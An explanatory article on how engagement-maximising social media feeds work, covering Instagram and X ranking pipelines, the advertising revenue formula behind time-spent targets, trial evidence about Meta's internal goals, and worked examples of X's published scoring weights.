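# How social media feeds that maximise engagement work, and what they do to users' time, attention and choices

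## What a recommended feed is

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger collection. Shops, search engines, streaming services and games all use them. On social media, the most important one fills the feed, the scrolling list of posts or videos that an app shows each user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter (now X) timeline and the YouTube homepage as examples. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said on the company's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps every day.

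Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a page last updated in June 2026, describes how Instagram chooses which posts to show someone who opens the app. Software gathers the available posts from accounts the person follows and removes those that break Instagram's rules. A fast model that uses little computing power narrows the rest to about 700. Other models then predict what the person would do with each post, such as skip it, send it to a friend or turn the sound on. The system scores about 500 posts and puts those with the highest scores at the top. One prediction, made only for the first post, is how likely it is to keep the person in the feed for the rest of their visit.

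Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a second system, which searches public posts across Instagram and adds some from accounts she does not follow. These are called out-of-network posts. A third system supplies advertisements, and she sees everything in one continuous list.

Most of the predictions are about engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as likes, replies, shares, clicks, watch time and return visits. The word is narrower here than in ordinary speech, where it suggests interest or commitment. A viewer who watches a video to the end because it appals her has engaged with it as much as one who loved it. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and lawmakers, makes the same point about comments. People comment on things they dislike as well as things they like, so a platform learns little from the mere fact that someone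 commented.

The list in front of her is an algorithmic feed, which means that a recommender system selects and orders the posts. If she taps "Following", she gets a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts she follows, newest first. Sorting by time is technically an algorithm too, but hardly anyone uses the word that way. Facebook also lets users switch to a chronological feed, but on both apps they have to find the option themselves.

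### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

Chronological feeds came first. Brookings notes that they are easy to build and easy to understand, since users always know that a post appears because someone they follow has just put it up. The original Instagram of 2010 combined a photo editor with a chronological feed of pictures from accounts the user had chosen.

Platforms then began ranking posts. Facebook dropped newest-first order in 2009 and Twitter did so in February 2016, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Instagram wants to change your news feed*, and Instagram announced the same move a month later. The posts still came mostly from accounts the user followed, but ranking changed their order and, for anyone who followed a lot of accounts, which posts they ever reached. In *Interesting News, Any Time You Visit* (2011), Tonkelowitz explained that Facebook would fit the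 order to the visitor's habits, so that someone back after a week might see a summary of top stories while someone on a fourth visit of the day would see recent news. By 2013 the median user had about 1,500 posts waiting each day, and Facebook put about 300 of them in the feed, an engineering manager told reporters, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?*. Instagram was more cautious at first, promising in *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) that every post would still be there, only in a different order.

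The third kind of feed works even if the user follows almost no one. TikTok reached the United States in 2018 with its For You page, where software picks videos from the whole app by predicting what each viewer will want to see next. Meta responded with Reels, its own short videos from strangers, on Instagram in 2020 and on Facebook in 2021. The best public figures on what followed come from an antitrust case that Meta won, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. Some of the remaining time went to celebrities, shops and newspapers that people follow, but Reels alone took up most of Americans' time on Instagram.

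Besides software, the court attributed the change to cheaper and faster mobile data, which made video practical anywhere, and to outdated friend lists, full of people the user knew ten or fifteen years ago. People were also posting less and sending things to group chats instead, so feeds had fewer posts from friends to show.

The shift has continued. In October 2026, Instagram was testing an option to open the app straight into Reels (Hutchinson, *Instagram tests option to open to Reels*, 2026). Zuckerberg told investors on the Meta call that social media had been through two eras, the first made up of posts from friends, family and followed accounts, and the second adding creators' work. He said the company would now add a huge body of material made with AI.

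### The case for ranking

Companies adopted ranking partly to hold people longer, but there is also a good argument that it helps users see the posts they care about most. Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's feed, wrote in *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) that users faced "far too much information for any one person to consume". His ideal feed was the ten posts a person would pick after looking through thousands. Instagram claimed in the same year that people missed 70% of their feeds on average. In an interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *The age of the Instagram algorithm is here*, its co-founder Kevin Systrom said the aim was to make the 30% they did see the best 30%.

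Newest-first order has its own bias. It favours whoever posts most often, so people who want an audience learn to flood the feed. Moehring and colleagues, who criticise engagement-maximising design, say that chronological feeds reward behaviour close to spam. These feeds also favour whoever posts just before the user looks, and people miss older posts when they don't scroll far enough. Facebook reported that when it tried moving those missed posts up, the share of posts people read rose from 57% to 70%. The test was on Facebook employees, so the figure may not apply to other users.

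This defence suits the second kind of feed better than the third. People whose friends post more than they can read need a filter. By the time Reels had spread, however, Instagram was running out of posts from friends and relatives to show, according to an internal presentation cited by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The recommender system fills that gap with material from a far larger pool. Its defenders can still reply that no one could search that pool by hand and that users like what the system picks. The judge accepted something close to this, describing Meta as a company "giving its customers what they want". Whether that description is right depends a good deal on how one finds out what people want.

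### How to read the evidence

Companies usually measure the effect of a product change with an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives users different versions of the product. Meta, for example, gave Reels to most Instagram users, withheld them from a control group, and found that people with Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app. Comparing heavy users of Reels with light users would not have shown whether Reels caused the extra time or whether people with more free time had sought out Reels. When users are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance was probably caused by the product.

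Outsiders can seldom alter a platform's feed, so the companies run most tests of this kind. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran one without X's help. They paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people finished the study.

A test still needs a measure of what users want. It can use their revealed preferences, which are inferred from what they do, or their stated preferences, which are what they say when asked. The two can differ. Meta's users said in surveys that they would like more posts from friends, but then spent their time on Reels. Moehring and colleagues compare this gap to eating potato chips on impulse when one might, on reflection, have chosen a healthy meal.

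The judge in the Meta case inferred what users wanted from their behaviour. In one experiment the court relied on, Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% for some users and cut it by 20% for others, and time spent hardly changed in either group. The court took this as a sign that users did not really want more from their friends. But the result fits equally well with users liking the extra posts and spending the same amount of time on Facebook, because time spent does not measure how much people like what they see.

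Researchers report the size of an effect in several ways that are easy to mix up. Percentage points are the difference between two percentages. Among people in the X experiment who started on the chronological feed, 82.1% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed later said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues give the gap as 5.2 percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures. In relative terms, the same gap is an increase of about 7%, which sounds larger. The figure of almost 50% for Reels is also relative, and means that time rose by almost half of the starting amount, whatever that was.

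Researchers use standard deviations (SD) to report results that have no natural unit, such as a score built from several survey questions. The SD measures how widely people are spread around the average. Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a day on an app, with an SD of 40 minutes. An effect of 0.14 SD would then be between five and six minutes. In the X experiment, moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised a combined engagement score by 0.14 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. By a common convention in psychology, 0.2 SD is small and 0.8 is large, so this is a small effect on any one person. Across hundreds of millions of people, it may be worth a lot to a company or matter a lot to a country.

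Each of these estimates has a margin of error. For the 0.14 SD effect, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.03 to 0.25 SD. For people who made the opposite switch, from algorithmic to chronological, engagement fell by 0.06 SD, with an interval from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.01. That range includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish whether switching the algorithm off changed engagement. The result is still fairly good evidence against a large change, as null results from big experiments often are.

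### Three questions about feeds

The easiest of the three questions to test is whether a feed's design increases the time people spend on it, because apps record time and companies can compare designs. An increase would not show whether the extra time is harmful, since people may be glad to have spent some of it and regret some of it.

If a recommended feed affects concentration, the effect would show up when the user has put the phone down and is trying to read or work, so the app's own logs are not much help in detecting it. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people who already struggle to concentrate may well reach for their phones more often.

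The hardest question is whether feeds steer choices that users believe are their own. Suppose a woman at a bus stop sees a video by a baker she has never heard of, likes it, and follows him. She would truthfully say that she chose to, yet software had picked that video out of an enormous number of others, and on a different morning it might have shown her a cyclist. A bookshop window also influences what people walking past choose, so influence alone proves little. It matters more how far the feed moves her from what she would otherwise have picked, and whether she could tell.

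## How advertising revenue becomes a ranking target

The software that picked the baker's video scored it against a target, and the company that set the target lives on advertising. Meta (2026) took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. Advertisers paid $63.06 billion of that, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Most people who scroll pay nothing, so their worth to the company depends on the ads they see. Four numbers multiplied together give the total:

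advertising revenue = users × minutes per user × ads per minute × price per ad

Suppose a small app has 1,000 daily users who each stay for 30 minutes, see one ad every two minutes and bring in one cent per ad. It earns $150 a day. If they stay for 33 minutes and nothing else changes, it earns $165. Revenue is always the product of these four numbers, but changing one often changes another. For instance, showing more ads may drive people away, and a glut of ad space can lower the price per ad.

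Meta publishes the average price per ad and the growth in ad impressions. Impressions are the number of ads shown, which is the first three terms multiplied together. In the third quarter of 2026, impressions rose 10% and the price rose 14%, EconoTimes reports. Since 1.10 × 1.14 is 1.254, advertising revenue should have grown by about 25.4%. Adding 10 and 14 gives too low a figure because the extra ads also sold at the higher price. The actual rise, from the $50.1 billion Meta reported a year earlier, was just under 26%. Rounding in the two published percentages is enough to explain the gap.

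About 3.64 billion people used a Meta app each day, 3% more than a year before, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. If users grew by 3% and ad impressions by 10%, the average user saw about 7% more ads. The average user brought in roughly $17 over the quarter, or 19 cents a day. These averages are rough because the count includes people who only use WhatsApp, where ads are still scarce.

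Meta's user growth has slowed. Meta (2025) counted 3.54 billion daily users in September 2025, up 8% in a year, and 3.58 billion that December. The number slipped to 3.56 billion by March 2026, which Meta (2026) blamed on internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia, before rising to 3.60 billion in June, according to Meta's second-quarter results (2026). The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Ads per user is calculated from the two columns before it.

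| Quarter | Daily users | Ads shown | Ads per user | Price per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +8% | +14% | +6% | +10% |
| Q4 2025 | +7% | +18% | +10% | +6% |
| Q1 2026 | +4% | +19% | +14% | +12% |
| Q2 2026 | +3% | +14% | +11% | +12% |
| Q3 2026 | +3% | +10% | +7% | +14% |

More than four in ten people alive already use one of these apps every day, so there are fewer new users left to find. Most of the recent growth in ad revenue has had to come from showing each person more ads and charging more for each one. Meta does not publish how much of the rise in ads per user comes from longer visits and how much from placing ads closer together.

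### From revenue to a team's goals

On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that two things drive revenue: the company's ability to "deliver engaging experiences" and how well it makes money from that engagement. These correspond to the two halves of the formula. Feed teams work on users and minutes, while advertising teams work on the number of ads and their price.

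What people do in the feed also helps Meta choose their ads. Li described models that study someone's activity on ordinary posts and ads together. Combined with other changes to the ad system, these models raised ad clicks by 8.3% and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wanted) by 15.7% on Facebook. An advertiser who gets more sales from an ad can afford to bid more for it, so engagement can raise the price of an ad as well as the number of ads people see.

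Meta regularly tells investors how much more time people are spending on its feeds. In the third quarter of 2025, Zuckerberg said better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, Meta's text-based app, by 10%. Video time on Instagram had grown by more than 30% in a year. In the second quarter of 2026, Li reported that total time on Instagram had grown by at least 10% over the year, largely because of better recommendations in its feed and in Reels. Video time on Facebook was up 9%. These explanations are Meta's own, and a growing supply of good videos may also have contributed.

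A ranking team can run an A/B test for a few weeks and see whether a new model makes people come back more often or stay longer. Teams use measures like these as goals and as evidence when deciding whether to launch a change, because they cannot set the price of an ad and would have to wait a long time to learn whether a model had made users loyal for years.

The effects can be very small. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta launched what Li called its largest single improvement to Reels ranking, a model that draws on a longer history of what each user has done. It raised the number of sessions on Instagram, roughly the number of visits, by 0.15%. An individual would never notice the change, but Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so it added at least 3 million visits a day. If advertising revenue rose in the same proportion, every $10 billion of it would grow by $15 million.

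Li also said that reshares and time spent had risen strongly, and called both "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". If so, a company can increase time spent and serve its users at once. But a company that uses these measures to decide what to launch will mistake some changes for improvements wherever the measures rise without better matching, however carefully it runs its tests.

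### Changing the target

Platforms have changed their targets several times, usually because people found a way to score well on the old one without giving users much. YouTube used to recommend videos people were likely to click. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, since a viewer who gave up after ten seconds counted the same as one who watched to the end. In 2012 it began to favour videos that kept people watching. Cristos Goodrow, who led the engineering work, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change and set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

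Watch time was harder to fake than a click and closer to what viewers valued. It also suited the business, because someone who keeps watching sees more ads.

Facebook made its best-known change in January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced that its product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions" instead of helping people find relevant content. The feed would rank posts higher when the software predicted that they would lead to comments, replies and reshares, especially between people who knew each other. He warned that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall. Facebook had already begun showing fewer viral videos, and he told investors that its recent changes had cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

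Facebook's revenue still grew while it was making those cuts. In the last quarter of 2017, the number of ads rose by only 4%, but the price per ad rose by 43%. A company can give up some of its users' time and still grow quickly if another term in the formula makes up for it, though this is easier when ad prices are rising fast.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), by Hagey and Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal, describes internal documents they obtained about the 2018 change. Staff had been worried that people were posting and commenting less, so Facebook had a commercial reason for the new target as well as the one it gave publicly. The new system rewarded reshared posts, and Facebook's researchers then found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among them. Political parties in Europe complained that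 the change pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80% negative.

The Polish figure is a party's account of its own conduct, and parties have other reasons to go negative. The documents are stronger evidence of how Facebook weighed the problem after its staff found it. In 2020 employees proposed giving less weight to predicted reshares. Facebook did so for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal note, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that was meant to make Facebook healthier.

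*How TikTok reads your mind*, a New York Times column by Smith, describes a leaked document for TikTok employees that lists the company's goals as "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". These goals are very broad, but the document was more specific about measurement. To gain more daily users, TikTok optimised for retention, meaning whether people come back, and for time spent. The document also contained a simplified scoring formula.

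### What the Los Angeles trial showed

More of Meta's internal goals became public in February 2026, when Zuckerberg testified before a jury in Los Angeles. A young woman known as Kaley had sued Meta and Google, claiming that the design of Instagram and YouTube harmed her as a child, and in March the jury found for her. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, chose documents that helped his case, but they still show what some people inside Meta were measuring and hoping for.

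In emails from 2014 and 2015, Zuckerberg set out aims to increase time spent by double-digit percentages, according to The Express Tribune (2026). He said Meta had once had such goals but had since changed its approach. Lanier reminded him that he had told Congress he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. Zuckerberg strongly denied that this statement was inaccurate.

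Lanier then turned to a 2022 document that listed "milestones" for average daily use of Instagram, rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. If the number of users, ad frequency and ad prices stayed the same, the extra six minutes would increase revenue by 15%. In another document, Mosseri, who by then ran Instagram, wrote that Reels had pushed time spent to record levels and that his personal "stretch goal" was to get on course to pass TikTok on that measure, the Texas television station KVIA reported. Zuckerberg told Lanier that the company now focused on "utility and value" and that time spent was a proxy for how Instagram was doing against its competitors.

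Zuckerberg's reading of the milestones is possible, because forecasting 46 minutes is different from ordering teams to reach it. Mosseri's note is harder to explain that way, because he explicitly stated a goal in terms of time and must have written it after Reels launched in 2020. Zuckerberg may well have stopped giving teams targets for minutes, but the people under him could still have competed for users' time. Some insiders were blunter. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* quotes one description shown in court, that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement in a maximally principle-less way".

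Lanier also showed documents with goals for increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, where the minimum age is 13, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes a line from the documents: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The jury also saw a finding that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back. This figure is hard to interpret because the station's two reports disagree about whether the comparison was with older users or with rival apps.

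Zuckerberg testified that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Instagram's revenue. If so, Meta has little to gain from them in the short term. But a child who starts using Instagram at 11 may keep using it for decades, so the line about tweens makes most sense as a long-term plan.

Lawsuits also add a cost that the revenue formula leaves out. Meta's operating income fell 37% in the third quarter of 2026 even though its revenue rose. EconoTimes reports that Meta's expenses included a $9.89 billion charge for an agreement with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' mental health and social media. Operating income would have risen without that charge.

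### When a worse feed earns more

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) examines when a platform profits from showing people things they would rather avoid. It starts by distinguishing how good an app is overall from how much a user wants to spend another minute on it. Content can lower the first and raise the second. For example, someone who comes across a vicious argument under a neighbour's post may wish she had never seen it, and still read forty replies to find out how it ends. Economists call such content a complement to time on the app.

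Nasty content drives some users away. Suppose it makes the rest spend 5% more time on the platform, while ad frequency and prices don't change. The platform can then lose up to 4.8% of its users before its revenue falls. If it loses 3%, it earns about 1.9% more than before (1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185), even though it has made its product worse. But many advertisers dislike appearing next to abuse, and if they pay 2% less per ad, the gain disappears.

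Experimental evidence supports the first part of the argument. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025), participants installed a browser extension that, for a randomly chosen group of them, hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. That group spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads, and what they wrote became less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic content makes people curious, and that they may engage with it without being better off.

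The experiment suggests that a platform could lose money by removing more abuse, at least over six weeks. It does not show that any company promotes abuse on purpose, since a system trained to predict engagement could promote abuse without anyone intending it to. Six weeks is also too short to show whether a calmer site would attract or keep more people over several years.

If every user pays a flat monthly fee, revenue is the number of subscribers times the fee, however long they spend on the platform. The nasty content that raised the advertising-funded platform's revenue by 1.9% would lower its revenue by 3% under a subscription, because 3% of users left. An extra hour of viewing would also cost the company a little, because it has to send the video.

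In practice the difference is smaller than this suggests. A subscription company also has reason to watch how much its customers use the service, because frequent users are less likely to cancel. Paying to remove ads from a feed does not by itself change how the feed ranks posts, and a company that still earns nearly everything from advertisers has little reason to build a second ranking system for the few who pay. Meta's apps earned about $1 billion from sources other than ads in the second quarter of 2026, less than 2% of their total revenue. Much of that $1 billion came from businesses paying to send messages on WhatsApp.

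### Whether bad feeds lose users

Zuckerberg gave the jury the platforms' usual answer when he asked why anyone would keep using a product that they felt was treating them badly, Michigan Public reported. By this reasoning, a company that annoys its users to gain a few extra minutes today should expect fewer users next year.

Goodrow recalls in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018) that YouTube stopped recommending trashy, tabloid-style videos during its push for a billion hours. Watch time among the affected viewers was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above its old level. A team that judged the change on watch time alone at three weeks would have cancelled it.

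The best evidence on how slowly people react comes from an experiment on the music streaming service Pandora. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2018), Huang, Reiley and Riabov varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard, and kept each listener at the same level for 21 months. Listeners who heard more ads listened less and were more likely to stop using the service. The full effect was three times as large as a month-long test would have found. Some listeners also switched to Pandora's paid, ad-free version. People may be even slower to notice that a feed has become a little angrier or emptier, or to blame the feed for it, because those changes are less obvious than extra ads.

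The reply therefore holds best when users can tell that a feed has got worse and have a better alternative, and when the company waits long enough to see them leave. Even then, being able to leave only protects users from a feed so bad that they would rather do without it. A woman who values messages from her sister but regrets the hour of videos that follows may keep the app for years because on balance she is better off with it, so her staying is not evidence that she wants to spend that hour on videos.

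Competition between platforms may not help users, even though a rival could offer the same messages without the regret. In Ichihashi and Kim's model in *Addictive Platforms* (2023), a platform can make its service more addictive, which makes people less happy to have joined but more inclined to spend another minute on it. When attention is scarce, each platform has a reason to do this to take time from the others, so more competition can leave users worse off. The result depends on the model's assumptions, and rivalry could still improve feeds where people choose an app for its overall quality. But Mosseri's stretch goal was about time taken from a rival, which is the kind of competition the model describes.

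## How a feed is retrieved, scored and ordered

A platform's goal, such as increasing time spent, affects users only through the posts its software chooses for them. Most platforms keep that software secret. X is the only major social network to have made parts of it public, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), so its code is the best place to see how software selects and orders posts to meet such a goal.

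In 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish the formula it used to score posts, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out. It later rebuilt the system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the first release of the new code to 20 January 2026. That release left out the weights, the numbers that set how much each predicted action counts towards a post's score. X published them in August, in an update that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X has changed some of the weights several times since.

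### Finding the candidates

When the woman from the bus stop opens X's For You feed, the software first collects her recent likes, replies and shares, the accounts she follows, and a record of posts it has already shown her, according to X's guide to its code (X, 2026). It then gathers candidates, which are posts it might show her but has not yet ranked.

Some candidates come from accounts she follows. X keeps recent posts in fast memory and can look these up in less than a thousandth of a second. Good posts from strangers are harder to find, because she has never told X which strangers she would like. To find them, X uses a two-tower model, which is a pair of neural networks. One network turns her history into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents her, and the other turns every post into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a person's embedding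 is similar to those of posts they are likely to engage with.

The software measures how well two embeddings align by taking their dot product. It multiplies the first number in one list by the first number in the other, does the same for each later pair, and adds the results. Real embeddings are long (256 numbers in the small model that X released), but two numbers are enough to show the idea. Say her embedding is (0.8, 0.1), a baking video's is (0.9, 0.2) and a cycling video's is (0.1, 0.9).

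baking: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

cycling: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17

The search returns the posts with the highest dot products, so it returns the baking video. In a real system, the numbers come from training and seldom have meanings as neat as "baking" for the first and "cycling" for the second.

This design is fast because X can work out each post's embedding in advance and use it for every user. When a user opens the app, the software needs only her embedding and a lot of simple arithmetic. The match is rough because neither network processes the user and the post together. Her embedding depends partly on what she has done recently. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the August code, a change in what she engages with should therefore change which strangers' posts the search finds.

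Together these searches produce a few thousand candidates. Filters then remove duplicates, posts that are too old, posts she wrote or has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing words she has muted. Public arguments about X's algorithm are mostly about the weights, which affect only the posts that remain. If the search misses a stranger's post, the ranking model never scores it, however much she would have liked it.

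### Predicting what she will do

A slower, more thorough model now evaluates the remaining posts. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model released by Elon Musk's company xAI. A chatbot's transformer predicts the next word from the words before it. X's version predicts what she would do with each new post from the sequence of things she did with earlier ones. It estimates how likely she is to like, reply to, repost or report the post, how likely she is to follow or mute its author, and how many seconds she will look at it.

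People who have read the code give different counts of the model's predictions. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale reports 22 weighted actions in the May version, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives about sixty predictions for August. These counts may cover different things, because the model can predict an action that has no effect on the score.

X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. In older systems, engineers chose which facts about a user and a post the model should consider, such as how often two people had interacted. X's transformer learns what is relevant from the user's history. But the claim covers only the predictions. Engineers still decide how much a predicted reply or mute counts towards a post's score, and those decisions reflect the company's priorities.

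The transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can save up to 750 scored posts and reuse them for three minutes. If a user refreshes the feed within that time and at least 500 of those posts are still available, X draws on them instead of starting again. This is one reason a quick refresh can bring up a feed much like the last one. Because posts are scored independently, the model can also give high scores to six posts about the same football match, and a later step has to deal with the repetition.

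### The scoring formula

X combines the predictions into one number for each post:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

For viewing time, the formula uses the predicted number of seconds instead of a probability. Actions that X wants more of have positive weights, and actions that suggest the user dislikes the post have negative weights.

The table shows how some of the weights have changed. PostEverywhere, which sells social media software, took the 2023 figures from documentation that X published that April. *X published the real rules of reach*, by the marketing firm Foreground Digital (2026), copies the August figures from the code. The most recent figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who read the early December release with the help of an AI model. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

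| Predicted action | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply, if the user and author follow each other | – | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| Sending the post in a direct message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
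| Each second of viewing | – | 0.004 | – |
| Tapping "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | – | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | – | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The 2023 figure of −74 covers negative feedback in general, so it does not match the "not interested" row exactly.

Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, so multiplying every weight by ten would leave the order unchanged. On X, the weight for a reply was 27 times the weight for a like in 2023 and ten times in August 2026. For a report, the ratio fell from 738 to 468, and then to about 331 when X raised the weight for a like. Comparisons between years are loose because the model that makes the predictions has also changed.

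According to a comment in the code, the weights differ so much because they reflect how often people take an action as well as how much X values it. Hardly anyone copies a link, so the predicted probability might be 0.001, which adds 0.02 to the score at a weight of 20. A like is far more common, so its probability might be 0.05, which adds 0.025 at a weight of 0.5. The two actions add about the same amount, although one weight is 40 times the other.

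### Two posts compared

Suppose only two posts are left. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph, and Post B is a stranger's complaint about parking. The model predicts that the woman is more likely to like the photograph, but that she would look at the complaint for longer and might well reply to it. The table uses the August weights, the latest set with all the necessary figures available.

| | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
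|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Reply (5) | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| Viewing time (0.004 per second) | 4 seconds | 0.016 | 10 seconds | 0.040 |
| Score | | 0.116 | | 0.305 |

The complaint easily outscores the photograph, and most of its score comes from a one-in-twenty chance of a reply. If the model also predicts a 0.001 probability that she will report the complaint, its score falls by 0.234 to 0.071, below the photograph's. The two would tie at a report probability of about 1 in 1,240. Using December's higher weight for likes, with the other weights unchanged, does not change the order with or without the predicted report.

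The score also depends on who wrote the post. If she and her friend follow each other, and the photograph is an original post, not a reply or repost, X adds 15 to the reply weight. The 0.01 probability of a reply then contributes 0.20 instead of 0.05, and the photograph's score rises from 0.116 to 0.266.

X added this bonus to reduce ragebait, posts designed to provoke people. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, because angry replies led the system to show people more of it. According to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026), he said that giving the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. Outsiders cannot check the claimed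 fall from the code, but the reasoning behind the change is sound. People reply to friends for different reasons than they reply to strangers who annoy them, and a single weight counts both kinds of reply equally.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

After X published the August weights, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. People made a similar mistake with the 2023 weights. For instance, *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* equates one reply that the post's author engages with to 150 likes.

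The formula multiplies the weights by predictions about one person, whereas these sums treat them as points for things people have already done. If the model predicts the same reactions to two posts from the woman at the bus stop, both get the same score for her, even if one has a million likes and the other has none. If one stranger reports the parking complaint, the formula doesn't take 234 points from it in everyone else's feed.

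Existing likes and reports can still matter in other ways. The model learns from past behaviour, so a wave of reports could change later predictions, and reports could also prompt X's moderation system to act, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes. Mick found that a post's first like and its 32nd each open another route for strangers to come across it. Likes can therefore help a post become a candidate, even though the scoring formula never counts them.

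### TikTok's formula

X's formula has the same basic form as the simplified one in the leaked TikTok document that Smith described in 2021:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is the predicted probability of an action, E(playtime) is the predicted watch time, and each V is the value TikTok assigns to that result, much like a weight on X. The simplified formula has no negative terms for reports or for tapping "not interested". The document did not reveal the values of V, so the formula doesn't show how many seconds of viewing count as much as a comment. It is several years old, which makes it better evidence of how TikTok approached ranking then than of how the app ranks videos today.

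### What happens after the sum

The software then makes several adjustments, which *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes in order. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X compresses its score into a narrow range just above zero, below the score of every post with a better balance.

Next, X can move one little-known post up the feed. In August, the post could rise to around 15th or 16th place if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it. By December the follower limit had risen to 50,000, and X offered these posts only to people who read the language, according to Mick. Without a step like this, a new author could be stuck, because the model ranks her posts low when it has little evidence that anyone likes them, and the low rank keeps it from getting more.

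X also reduces the scores of authors who appear more than once. Third-party documentation on Mintlify sets out the calculation, which with the August settings becomes:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

Here k is the number of higher-scoring candidates by the same author. An author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. No post keeps less than 25%.

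Out-of-network posts keep 75% of their score. In the example, this cuts the stranger's parking complaint from 0.305 to 0.229, even with no predicted reports. The friend's photograph, which scored 0.266 with the bonus for mutual follows, now comes first. If the complaint were also the stranger's second-best candidate, its score would drop to 0.143. The 75% rule also applies to replies and reposts from accounts she follows, so only their original posts keep the full score.

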